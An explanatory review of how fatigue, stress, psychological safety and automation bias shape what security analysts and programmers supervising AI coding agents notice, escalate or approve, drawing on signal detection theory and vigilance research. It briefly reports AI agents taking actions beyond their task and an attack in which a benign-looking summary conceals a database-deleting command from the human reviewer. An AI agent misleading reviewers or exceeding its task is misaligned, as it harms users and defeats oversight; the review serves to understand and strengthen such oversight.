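# How fatigue, stress and low psychological safety change what people notice, escalate and hand over to automated tools

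## What a human reviewer decides, and what can impair the decision

Many organisations have a person check an automated system's output before it leads to action. For example, a security analyst reads an alert before anyone disconnects a laptop from the network, and a programmer approves a command before an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps) runs it on her machine. A reviewer is a person who judges an alert, a machine recommendation or a proposed machine action. Their judgement can be impaired by tiredness, pressure, fear of blame, or a machine that gives confident answers without showing how it reached them.

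Much of the recent evidence comes from computer security, because reviewers there make the same kind of judgement repeatedly. They work in a security operations centre (SOC), which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents.

### The path of an alert

An alert starts with a detection rule, a query that software runs on every record in a stream of computer activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces one from a large public collection. The rule fires when someone deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks on a Windows machine, including those of the antivirus program Windows Defender. An intruder might do this to weaken the machine's defences, but a routine software upgrade also does it.

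Suppose the rule fires on an office laptop. The alert joins a queue, which at one centre studied grew by tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a first-line analyst, usually junior, picks it up. She can close it or escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more authority, knowledge or time. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC work through 400 investigations. They sorted the information an analyst can consult into four kinds: whether the rule is relevant to this customer, what other alerts surround this one, how the machine has been behaving, and what evidence there is of an attack. The analysts looked at the machine's behaviour in 97% of investigations and at each of the other three in roughly half. The median investigation took four actions.

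Alerts are hard to judge partly because an alert can be correct and still not matter. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) distinguish false alarms, where no security event took place, from benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The Defender upgrade is a benign trigger. One interviewee estimated that 99% of the alarms in their centre were false positives, and Alahmadi and colleagues interpret most of these as benign triggers. To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst has to know the environment, and the alert itself often doesn't help.

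If she escalates the alert, a senior analyst investigates and can correct her, but if she closes it, perhaps nobody will look at it again, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. If closing it was a mistake, the centre is unlikely to find out soon. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage detection rules and found barely any feedback about missed attacks. A needless escalation, by contrast, takes up a colleague's time that same day.

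After enough harmless Defender alerts, someone will want to stop them, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran review the options. The maintainer of a noisy rule rarely has the authority to remove the harmless activity. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work, and often nothing in the record distinguishes harmless activity from malicious activity. Lowering the severity leaves the number of alerts unchanged, and deleting the rule gives up the coverage. The remaining option is an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from alerting in a given circumstance. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion to this rule so that it no longer fires when the name of the acting account ends in a dollar sign, which marks a machine account. The fix was sensible, since every Defender upgrade had been raising an alert. However, the exclusion has no expiry date, and an intruder who acts through a machine account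 can now delete the same tasks without setting off this rule.

### Three decisions, for alerts and for AI agents

The analyst and her colleagues made three decisions: whether the alert deserved attention (notice), whether to raise it with someone else (escalate), and whether to take the machine's answer as it stood or let the machine settle such cases from then on (accept or automate). The exclusion was a decision of the third kind, as is closing an alert because a tool gave it a low severity score. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists that habit among the ways analysts cope with a stream of poor alerts. The three decisions need different remedies. For example, a kinder manager does not help an analyst who never opened the alert, and a well-rested analyst who spots the attack may still not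 tell anyone.

A programmer who supervises an AI agent makes the same decisions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In one example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

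To notice a problem, the programmer first has to read the line. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests; 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. If something looks odd, she can raise it with a colleague who knows the code, but a programmer working alone has no senior analyst on shift. One interviewee in the study asked a second AI agent to assess the first one's conclusions.

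Then she can approve the command once, click "don't ask again", or write a standing rule that allows a whole class of commands. A rule that allows every Python command in practice allows any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the SOC's exclusion, a rule written in one irritated moment settles all the later cases. Anthropic has now made this choice for many users. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans start in a mode where an automated classifier, instead of the user, judges each action and blocks the risky ones.

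The easy answer is to let the event pass, whether the reviewer is closing an alert or approving a request, but only the approval sets off a new action. Requiring a person to decide does not guarantee much scrutiny. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action an AI agent could take freely, had to ask about or could never take. Under those rules, 148 actions that overstepped the task went ahead. Users had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically.

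### Three things called fatigue

People use "fatigue" for at least three conditions, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

Sleep loss from short nights or a run of night shifts affects everything a reviewer does, and she recovers by sleeping. Time on task affects even a well-rested reviewer within a single session. The longer she monitors, the fewer problems she detects, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A break or a change of task may be enough to reverse it.

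Reviewers who see many false or unimportant alerts learn to respond less to them. This is habituation, or alert fatigue in the strict sense. Approval fatigue is the same response to repeated permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A rested analyst can show habituation in the first minute of her shift, and only towards one noisy rule, while she stays attentive to the rest of the queue. Sleep will not fix this as long as the rule keeps producing false alerts.

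Definitions in the literature do not always keep these conditions apart. Ndichu and colleagues say alert fatigue emerges when at least one of three quantities exceeds what a given centre tolerates. One is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and another is the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious. The last is the loss of accuracy over a shift,

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t),

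where Q(t) is the analysts' accuracy after time t on shift. A centre could measure this, which is its merit. But on a night shift ΔQ would mix sleepiness, hours at the screen and the effect of all the harmless alerts since the shift began, and the formula leaves the cause open.

An experiment that Anthropic published with its product change has the same problem. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who had seen more prompts had also worked longer, so either habituation or time on task could explain the drop. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful throughout. Anthropic also used the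 result to support its own product decision.

### Workload, stress and psychological safety

Workload is how much a task demands of a person relative to the time and attention she has for it. For an analyst reviewing alerts, it depends on how many there are, how hard they are and how soon she must deal with them. Stress is her physical and mental response when a demand or threat seems to exceed what she can handle. Workload and stress often rise together, but a long queue of easy cases may wear an analyst out without causing her stress, and one ambiguous alert from an unforgiving customer can be stressful even on a quiet night.

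These pressures can also push the same decision in opposite directions. A long queue gives analysts a reason to close alerts quickly, but fear of blame can make them escalate more. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described this in centres that monitor outside customers, where analysts feel pressure to raise anything suspicious so that they don't look incompetent or incur fines. One engineer said most analysts are "afraid not to raise them to the customer". The extra escalations create more noise for whoever receives them. The effect of stress on escalation therefore depends on which mistake analysts expect to be punished for.

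Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask, object or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. It concerns how other people will react when someone speaks, and several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it:

- **Comfort.** A psychologically safe team may have quite unpleasant meetings, because its members contradict one another. A comfortable team may be pleasant because nobody does.
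- **Self-confidence.** An analyst who is certain she has found an intrusion may still keep quiet if the last person who woke the senior analyst for nothing became a joke. An unsure newcomer may ask freely in a team that welcomes questions.
- **Trust in a tool.** This is a belief about a machine. Colleagues who speak their minds to one another can still accept every verdict of a bad classifier.

Sitting near a manager makes it easier to ask about a doubtful alarm. In one in-house centre that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, an analyst could turn round and ask the manager, who sat three feet away. Whether the analyst asks presumably also depends on how the manager responded to the last question.

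### Automation bias and opaque systems

Automation bias means following wrong machine advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

Tsegai and colleagues' tests show how an omission could come about. They had a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind current chatbots, do the first-line analyst's job using five approaches. The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, and every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. (A system that Tsegai and colleagues then designed missed 3.1% of them.) A miss by the model involves automation bias only if a human analyst takes the lack of a flag from the model as proof that nothing happened, and so never opens the log that would have shown her the intrusion.

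*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to work at Google DeepMind on attacks that show the human reviewer a harmless-looking summary. For example, a summary might read "remove temporary files" above a command that deletes a customer database. A reviewer who can see the command but approves it because of the summary has made an error of commission.

Neither error on its own proves over-reliance, which means accepting machine output more often than its accuracy warrants. Someone who follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but may still be relying on the tool sensibly. Showing over-reliance requires many decisions and a record of how often the machine was right.

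A reviewer is also less able to check a system's output when the system is opaque, meaning that she cannot see the evidence or steps behind that output. In Alahmadi and colleagues' study, analysts complained of "black-box" alarms from their detection tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it examined, where the prompt showed a command but left the user to work out what it would do to her files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further, arguing that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see into the system. An agent's account of its own action does not provide that independent view, because it is more output from the same system.

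An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that security classification can keep analysts from seeing the customer network diagrams they need to judge an alarm.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because the researcher can keep the alerts the same and change one thing, such as how long the reviewer has slept, but the setting is artificial. Even Kersten and colleagues, who worked with a live SOC and its real alerts, had to inject ten attacks because real ones are so rare. As a result, 22 of their 200 alerts (11%) belonged to attacks, compared with about 0.01% measured at a centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite. This difference matters in any theory of detection, including signal detection theory, which treats a reviewer's ability to distinguish real problems from harmless ones separately from her readiness to report them. A reviewer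 has far more reason to keep looking when one alert in nine belongs to an attack than when one in ten thousand does.

Anthropic's logs, which record what people do when no researcher is watching, show that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The logs can't show whether users read the prompts, and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic compares this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. That suggests users are capable of saying no, but a plan may also contain more to disagree with than a single command.

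To learn why people decide as they do, researchers have to ask them. Of the 17 people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed, 16 mentioned false positives as a test of a rule's quality and only three mentioned missed attacks. According to the interviews, this is because too many alerts can overwhelm the analysts and even take down the systems they work on. People report their own attention less reliably than their reasons. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

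An incident investigation reconstructs a single failure and can trace a warning from person to person to show where it stopped. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that in the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. But investigators already know which alarm mattered, and it may not have stood out in the queue. To judge the people in Minneapolis fairly, investigators would also need to know how many similar alarms they had been right to ignore.

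## Theory: why overloaded reviewers miss, ignore and accept

An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may have seen nothing wrong, or may have seen something slightly odd and decided it wasn't worth waking anyone for. The centre's records show a closed alert in both cases, but signal detection theory lets researchers separate the two.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the analyst sums up everything she knows about an alert as a single number, its suspiciousness. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* bases the theory on an assumption like this. Attacks score higher on average than harmless events, but both vary, so a quiet attack can score lower than a clumsy software upgrade. On a graph, the scores form two overlapping bell curves.

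The analyst has to choose a score above which she calls an alert an attack. This is her criterion. An attack that scores above it is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. A harmless event that scores above it is a false alarm. Sensitivity (d', pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and researchers calculate it from two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

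The hit rate is the share of attacks she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events she flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

If the analyst becomes more willing to flag things, her hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise and d' stays the same. To raise d', she has to get better at telling the cases apart, perhaps by learning which machines are due for an upgrade.

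The model simplifies a good deal. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on monitoring, lists objections that Broadbent raised in 1971, including a doubt that people can arrange different kinds of evidence along one scale. An analyst faces this difficulty when weighing a customer's network layout against a machine's recent behaviour.

### A queue with five attacks in it

In this invented example, a SOC receives 50,000 alerts a day, of which five are attacks, and its analysts count as one reviewer who judges every alert. The base rate (the share of all cases that are real problems) is 1 in 10,000. The table shows an average day under three conditions.

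| Reviewer | d' | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, lenient criterion | 2.93 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5 | about 2,500 |
| Rested, strict criterion | 2.93 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.4 | about 500 |
| Tired, strict criterion | 2.40 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 2.4 | about 500 |

With the lenient criterion, the reviewer finds 4.5 of the five attacks, but only about one in 560 of the alerts she flags is an attack. With the strict criterion, she sends her colleagues 2,000 fewer false alarms a day but misses nearly one more attack. Fatigue then makes her miss another attack a day without reducing false alarms. To return to a hit rate of 0.90, the tired reviewer would have to accept a false-alarm rate of about 0.13, which means flagging some 6,600 harmless alerts a day.

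Which criterion is better depends on how rare attacks are and on what each mistake costs. In Landy's derivation, the reviewer should flag an alert when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. If correct decisions cost nothing, this comes to:

β = (harmless alerts ÷ attacks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the invented centre the first ratio is 9,999. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the rested reviewer's best policy would be to flag almost nothing. She would catch about 5% of attacks and raise a false alarm roughly once in ten days. Nobody would run a SOC like that, because a miss is far worse. By the formula, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 is best if one miss is as bad as about 5,900 false alarms, and a rate of 0.01 is best if one miss is as bad as about 800.

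Few centres write down the trade-off they accept between one kind of error and another, but every threshold implies one. Scurich (2022) makes this point about aviation security, where officials' decisions assume a trade-off that may not maximise safety and may not be acceptable to everyone affected.

False alarms also do more harm as a team gets busier, because the half hour spent on one is taken from another investigation. A stricter criterion may therefore be sensible in an overloaded centre. However, Landy reports that when signals are rare or one kind of error matters much more than the other, people typically shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Baggage screeners have an especially awkward job, because bombs are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one could be disastrous, which favours a lenient one.

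The same arithmetic applies to the software that produces the alerts. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate, but he had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of industrial plants. Ndichu and colleagues still count this base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

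An analyst who stops reacting urgently to alarms that are usually false has judged them correctly, but an intruder can exploit her slower response. Axelsson cites an old piece of security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

### Why detection falls with time on watch

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched. According to Gawron, this vigilance decrement was greatest when signals were brief, faint, rare and simple. It could result from lower sensitivity (d'), a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or more frequent lapses, when the watcher isn't taking in the screen at all. *Beyond detection rate* points out that researchers who record only the share of signals detected cannot tell which of these happened.

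The most popular explanation is that watching drains a limited supply of mental resources. Gawron quotes Warm, Dember and Hancock, who described vigilance tasks as "exacting, capacity-draining assignments" and rejected the idea that watchers have too little to do. If they are right, a tired analyst still looks at each alert but gets less information from it, which most naturally means a lower d'. However, researchers have no agreed way to measure these resources apart from the performance they are supposed to explain. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "qualitative and vague" at best.

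Other researchers blame boredom. When nothing happens for a long time, the watcher's mind wanders, and she can miss an obvious attack as easily as a subtle one. A related theory, which Gawron attributes to Welford, is that the decrement comes from falling arousal (physical and mental alertness). Caffeine, nicotine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock reduced the decrement or improved detection. But newly trained operators declined more steeply than experienced ones, even though they seemed more alert and better motivated.

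Their training may explain this. To teach quickly, instructors show trainees many signals in a short time, so the trainees come to expect the same rate at work. As they discover how rare real signals are, they change their criterion and report fewer. This change may reinforce itself. A watcher who misses signals underestimates how common they are, so she becomes stricter about what she reports and misses more. Gawron calls this the vicious circle hypothesis.

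How far this circle lowers the hit rate depends on the reviewer's sensitivity. Suppose the reviewer in the invented SOC starts with the strict criterion, learns which of her flagged alerts were attacks, and assumes there were no others. She then adjusts her criterion by Landy's formula and repeats the process. With a d' of 2.93, her hit rate falls from 0.73 to about 0.68 and stops there, but with a d' of 2.40 it falls from 0.53 to about 0.36. Feedback about missed attacks would break the circle, but the rule writers Vermeer and colleagues interviewed got almost none.

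These explanations can all be partly right, but the experiments do not favour the most popular one. For example, in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) found much stronger evidence for lapses and a stricter criterion than for lost sensitivity.

### Stress and the narrowing of attention

Too much arousal can also do harm. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that as arousal rises, people use a narrower range of cues, dropping those at the edge of the task first. This helps at first, because many of those cues are distractions, but if arousal keeps rising, people start to lose information they need.

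In a SOC, the peripheral cues might be the other alerts around the one on screen, or whether the rule makes sense for this customer. The analysts Kersten and colleagues observed already skipped each of these in about half of their investigations. If Easterbrook was right, analysts under stress would keep looking at the machine's own behaviour but skip the context more often. This would do the most harm with benign triggers, because analysts can only tell from the context that they are harmless. An analyst who can't identify a benign trigger has a lower d' for such alerts, and her criterion determines whether she closes or escalates too many of them.

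Easterbrook's proposal is compatible with the finding that noise and caffeine help people keeping watch. Some extra arousal may help a bored analyst at four in the morning, but the same analyst may already have too much during a major incident.

### Why people stop watching a machine that works

Overloaded reviewers can save attention by relying on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), covers both complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for her attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends on attention. An analyst who is thinking about her next case may open the log behind an automated verdict, fail to take in the line that contradicts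 it, and still believe she has checked.

Saving attention in this way is reasonable as long as the machine is right, and she has little reason to stop if it usually is. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, saw a deeper problem in the job itself. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, but Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

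Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The designer therefore adds an automatic alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator also cannot repeat the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant uses the computer for certain decisions that it makes faster and on more information than she can. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, she has no good basis for that judgement either. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task".

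Taking over is no easier than monitoring. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be effectively inexperienced after years of monitoring. She also needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. When the automation hands back control, something has usually gone wrong already, so the task is harder than normal. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

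Not all of this applies to reviewers of alerts and AI agents. A SOC analyst has a full queue rather than an empty screen, although Gawron notes that performance can decline even at 30 signals a minute. More importantly, checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. A programmer who could not have written a long database script may still see that one line deletes the customer table. Bainbridge's argument applies more fully when checking means redoing the work. For example, if an AI model closes an alert after reading hundreds of log entries, the analyst would have to read them all to know whether the model was right.

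### Checking as a choice

Checking costs time and effort, and usually turns up nothing. A reviewer who weighed this up would check an output when

p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss she would prevent, and C is the cost of the check. Fatigue raises C because concentrating takes more effort, and it lowers q because she overlooks more. A long queue also raises C, since each check delays other work. An opaque system does both kinds of damage.

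Suppose that 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a reviewer checks 30% of them at random, and a check finds 80% of errors. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still get through is

0.02 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.0152,

or 1.52%. In a thousand outputs with 20 errors, she catches about five. A manager who hears that a person reviews the tool's work would probably guess a higher number.

The result changes if she doesn't choose at random. If the 30% she checks contain 60% of the errors, because the bad outputs look doubtful, 1.04% get through. If they contain only 10% of the errors, because the bad outputs look more polished than the good ones, 1.84% get through. How well she chooses which outputs to check may therefore matter more than how many she checks.

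She also learns from experience to check less. At these rates she finds one error in about 63 checks, which takes about two hours if each check takes two minutes. After 50 checks, there is a 45% chance that she has found no errors. If the tool improves until only 0.2% of its outputs are wrong, finding one error takes about 21 hours. It may then be quite rational for her to stop checking, and even without her checks, fewer errors get through than when she was checking the old tool. This reasoning fails if the remaining errors are much more harmful, as they could be when an agent has permission to delete things.

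The organisation and the reviewer may also put different values into the inequality. The reviewer bears C herself, in effort and a growing queue, while L falls mostly on the company or its customers unless someone blames her. So an amount of checking that is about right for her may be too little for the company.

People do not always accept more of a machine's answers when they are busier. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators left most task assignment to the computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Perhaps they did not trust it when it mattered. Bainbridge also mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The effect of workload on acceptance therefore depends on whether accepting the machine's answer saves the reviewer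 work and whether she trusts it.

### From noticing to stopping

A reviewer who notices an attack hasn't stopped it yet. When stopping it depends on her telling someone else, the chance of success is

P(stopped) = P(noticed) × P(raised, given noticed) × P(acted on, given raised).

Suppose a team notices 80% of problems, raises half of those it notices, and acts on 90% of those it raises. It then stops 36% of all problems. If better displays helped the team notice 95% of problems, it would stop 43%. If it instead still noticed 80% but raised 80% of those, it would stop 58%. Fear of blame is one reason people keep quiet about problems they have noticed.

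The chain also shows why a reviewer's criterion shouldn't be judged by her hit rate alone: it may also affect how closely the next team reads what she escalates. Assume that the analysts in the invented SOC escalate everything they flag. With the lenient criterion they pass on 90% of attacks, but only about one in 560 escalations is a real attack, and the senior team may stop reading closely. If it acts on half of the attacks it receives, the centre stops 45% of all attacks. With the strict criterion the analysts pass on only 73% of attacks, but about one in 140 escalations is real. If the senior team now acts on 80% of the attacks it receives, the centre stops 58%. These response rates are invented, and real ones could reverse the result. The centre would need to measure how the senior team responds to different volumes of escalations before choosing a criterion for the junior team.

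For a programmer working alone with an AI agent, the last two steps become a single click to refuse a dangerous command. Whether she refuses it then depends almost entirely on the first step, noticing that it is dangerous.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different patterns of error, so researchers can test them against each other. The table gives the pattern each one predicts and a result that would count against it.

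| Explanation | Expected pattern | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | d' falls with time, and subtle attacks suffer most | Reviewers miss obvious attacks just as often |
| Mind-wandering | Reviewers miss obvious and subtle attacks alike | Only borderline cases suffer |
| Stricter criterion | Hits and false alarms both fall, and d' holds steady | Hits fall while false alarms stay level or rise |
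| Narrowed attention | Under stress, reviewers drop secondary evidence first | They consult the same evidence as before |
| Attention drawn away from the machine | Missed machine errors increase when other tasks compete | Competing tasks make no difference |
| Effort weighed against benefit | Reviewers check more when checks get cheaper or errors costlier | Cost and stakes make no difference |

To use the first three rows, researchers need to know which alerts were attacks and how obvious each one was. A live SOC rarely knows this about the alerts its analysts closed, so someone has to plant test attacks, which must be rare enough not to change what the analysts expect.

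Even then, d' can mislead. Suppose the rested reviewer with the strict criterion takes in nothing from one alert in five and closes those alerts. Her hit rate drops from 0.73 to 0.58 and her false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.008. Her calculated d' falls from 2.93 to about 2.61, even though she is as good as ever at telling attacks from harmless events in the alerts she reads. To detect these lapses, researchers would have to include some attacks that no attentive analyst could miss and count how many she missed.

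## Laboratory experiments on fatigue, stress and false alarms

In laboratory experiments, people usually miss more signals when they watch for longer and when signals are rarer. It is less clear whether this is because they become less sensitive to signals or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them.

### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to find how long airborne radar operators should stay on watch. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in every 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, and the watcher had to report each skip.

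According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly for the rest of it. Watchers who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to make people more alert. He told some watchers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Others waited for a telephone message during a two-hour watch. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came and the caller urged them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since the danger warning alone had no effect.

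Mackworth's results show how many skips people missed, but not why. Researchers began to separate sensitivity from criterion in the early 1960s. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, describes how they disagreed from the start. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers adopted a stricter criterion over time but lost no sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that paused briefly, found that sensitivity (d') fell.

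Later experiments mostly supported Broadbent and Gregory. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall as time passed while d' stayed the same, as would be expected if people were adopting a stricter criterion.

To reconcile the results, Parasuraman argued in 1979 that d' falls only when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, some listeners had to pick out a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which requires remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but d' declined only among people who judged loudness at the faster rate.

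A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity loss was much more common than that. They pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies, and d' fell during the watch in the great majority of them, by 0.73 standard deviations on average. However, the Dalhousie review gives reasons to doubt this result. Many vigilance experiments produce so few false alarms that d' is hard to estimate, and lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity.

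The evidence that people become stricter is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become less able to tell signals from harmless events. By Parasuraman's rule, analysts should be at little risk of losing sensitivity because, although they compare alerts with a remembered picture of what is normal, they judge far fewer than 30 a minute. But a network display contains much more information than a tone, so a rate that is slow for tones may be too fast for alerts.

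### A simulated network watch

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested 24 volunteers from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area on a display with two columns of internet addresses, each address with a port number (an identifier for a channel of communication). At regular intervals, a new entry appeared at the top of each column and pushed the others down. The volunteers had three seconds to press the spacebar if a new entry exactly matched one already in its column. Each volunteer watched for 40 minutes without a break.

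Sawyer and colleagues varied how often the display changed and what share of the changes contained a match. They had tried faster rates in pilot tests, but people could not do the task at 24 changes a minute, which vigilance researchers usually treat as the upper limit of a slow rate. The table shows the share of matches that each group of six people detected.

| Changes per minute | Share with a match | First 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes |
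|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 16 | 5% | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 20% | 95.8% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 20% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Average detection stayed near 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69%. Pace had a larger effect, with people detecting 89% of matches at the slower rate and 66% at the faster one over the whole watch. They also detected a larger share of matches when matches were common (83%) than when they were rare (72%).

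The groups were small, and the six people in the slow group with rare matches saw only four matches each in ten minutes. Their drop from 87.5% to 75% means that together they detected 18 matches instead of 21. The overall decline was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show whether the decline differed between groups.

Sawyer and colleagues suggest that motivation sustained the volunteers' performance until their mental resources ran low. The data don't rule out that the volunteers adopted a stricter criterion for responding. The researchers did not analyse false alarms because they made up less than 1% of responses, and without false-alarm data nobody can calculate how sensitivity (d') changed.

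They recommend 30-minute shifts for this kind of monitoring. That would suit a display where signals soon disappear, but an alert in a SOC queue usually stays there until someone opens it. Their warning about pace and rarity applies more widely. An intruder could flood a network with activity that triggers detection rules but looks harmless to a person. Real attacks would then be a smaller share of what analysts see, and analysts would have to work faster to keep up.

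### Sleep loss and pressure

Sleep researchers often use an even simpler test, the psychomotor vigilance task, which Dinges and Powell described in 1985. A person responds to a timer as fast as she can, over and over, usually for ten minutes or less. Researchers commonly count any response that takes half a second or longer as a lapse. According to *The vigilance decrement*, sleep loss has moderate to large effects on performance, whether people lose part of a night's sleep or all of it. The effects appear even when the test lasts only three minutes.

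The test detects sleepiness well, but it leaves out most of what a reviewer does. Every appearance of the timer calls for the same response, so the person never has to decide whether an event is harmless. The results therefore can't show whether a tired analyst becomes worse at recognising attacks or less willing to report them. A half-second lapse also matters little if the alert is still on the screen afterwards.

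Around 1960, Wilkinson found that losing one night's sleep impaired people on long, monotonous tests but not on complex or stimulating ones. If this holds in a SOC, an analyst on her second night shift might handle a major incident fairly well and then miss something in the routine queue. Her manager couldn't reliably judge how tired she was from her work on the incident.

Stress is hard to study in the laboratory because a short computer task rarely threatens anyone. Sawyer and colleagues instead measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. People who watched the faster display rated their workload at 60 out of 100 on average, against 48 for the slower one, and missed more matches. The faster display also gave them less time to look, so these results don't show that feeling overloaded caused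 the misses.

Extra pressure had mixed effects on Mackworth's watchers, who ignored the supposed danger but responded to the phone call. Nobody in either experiment risked a reprimand for a mistake. The researchers also did not record which evidence people consulted, so their results cannot test Easterbrook's proposal that people under stress drop secondary cues first.

### Rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, even when they must respond to every display. Their volunteers searched pictures that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner.

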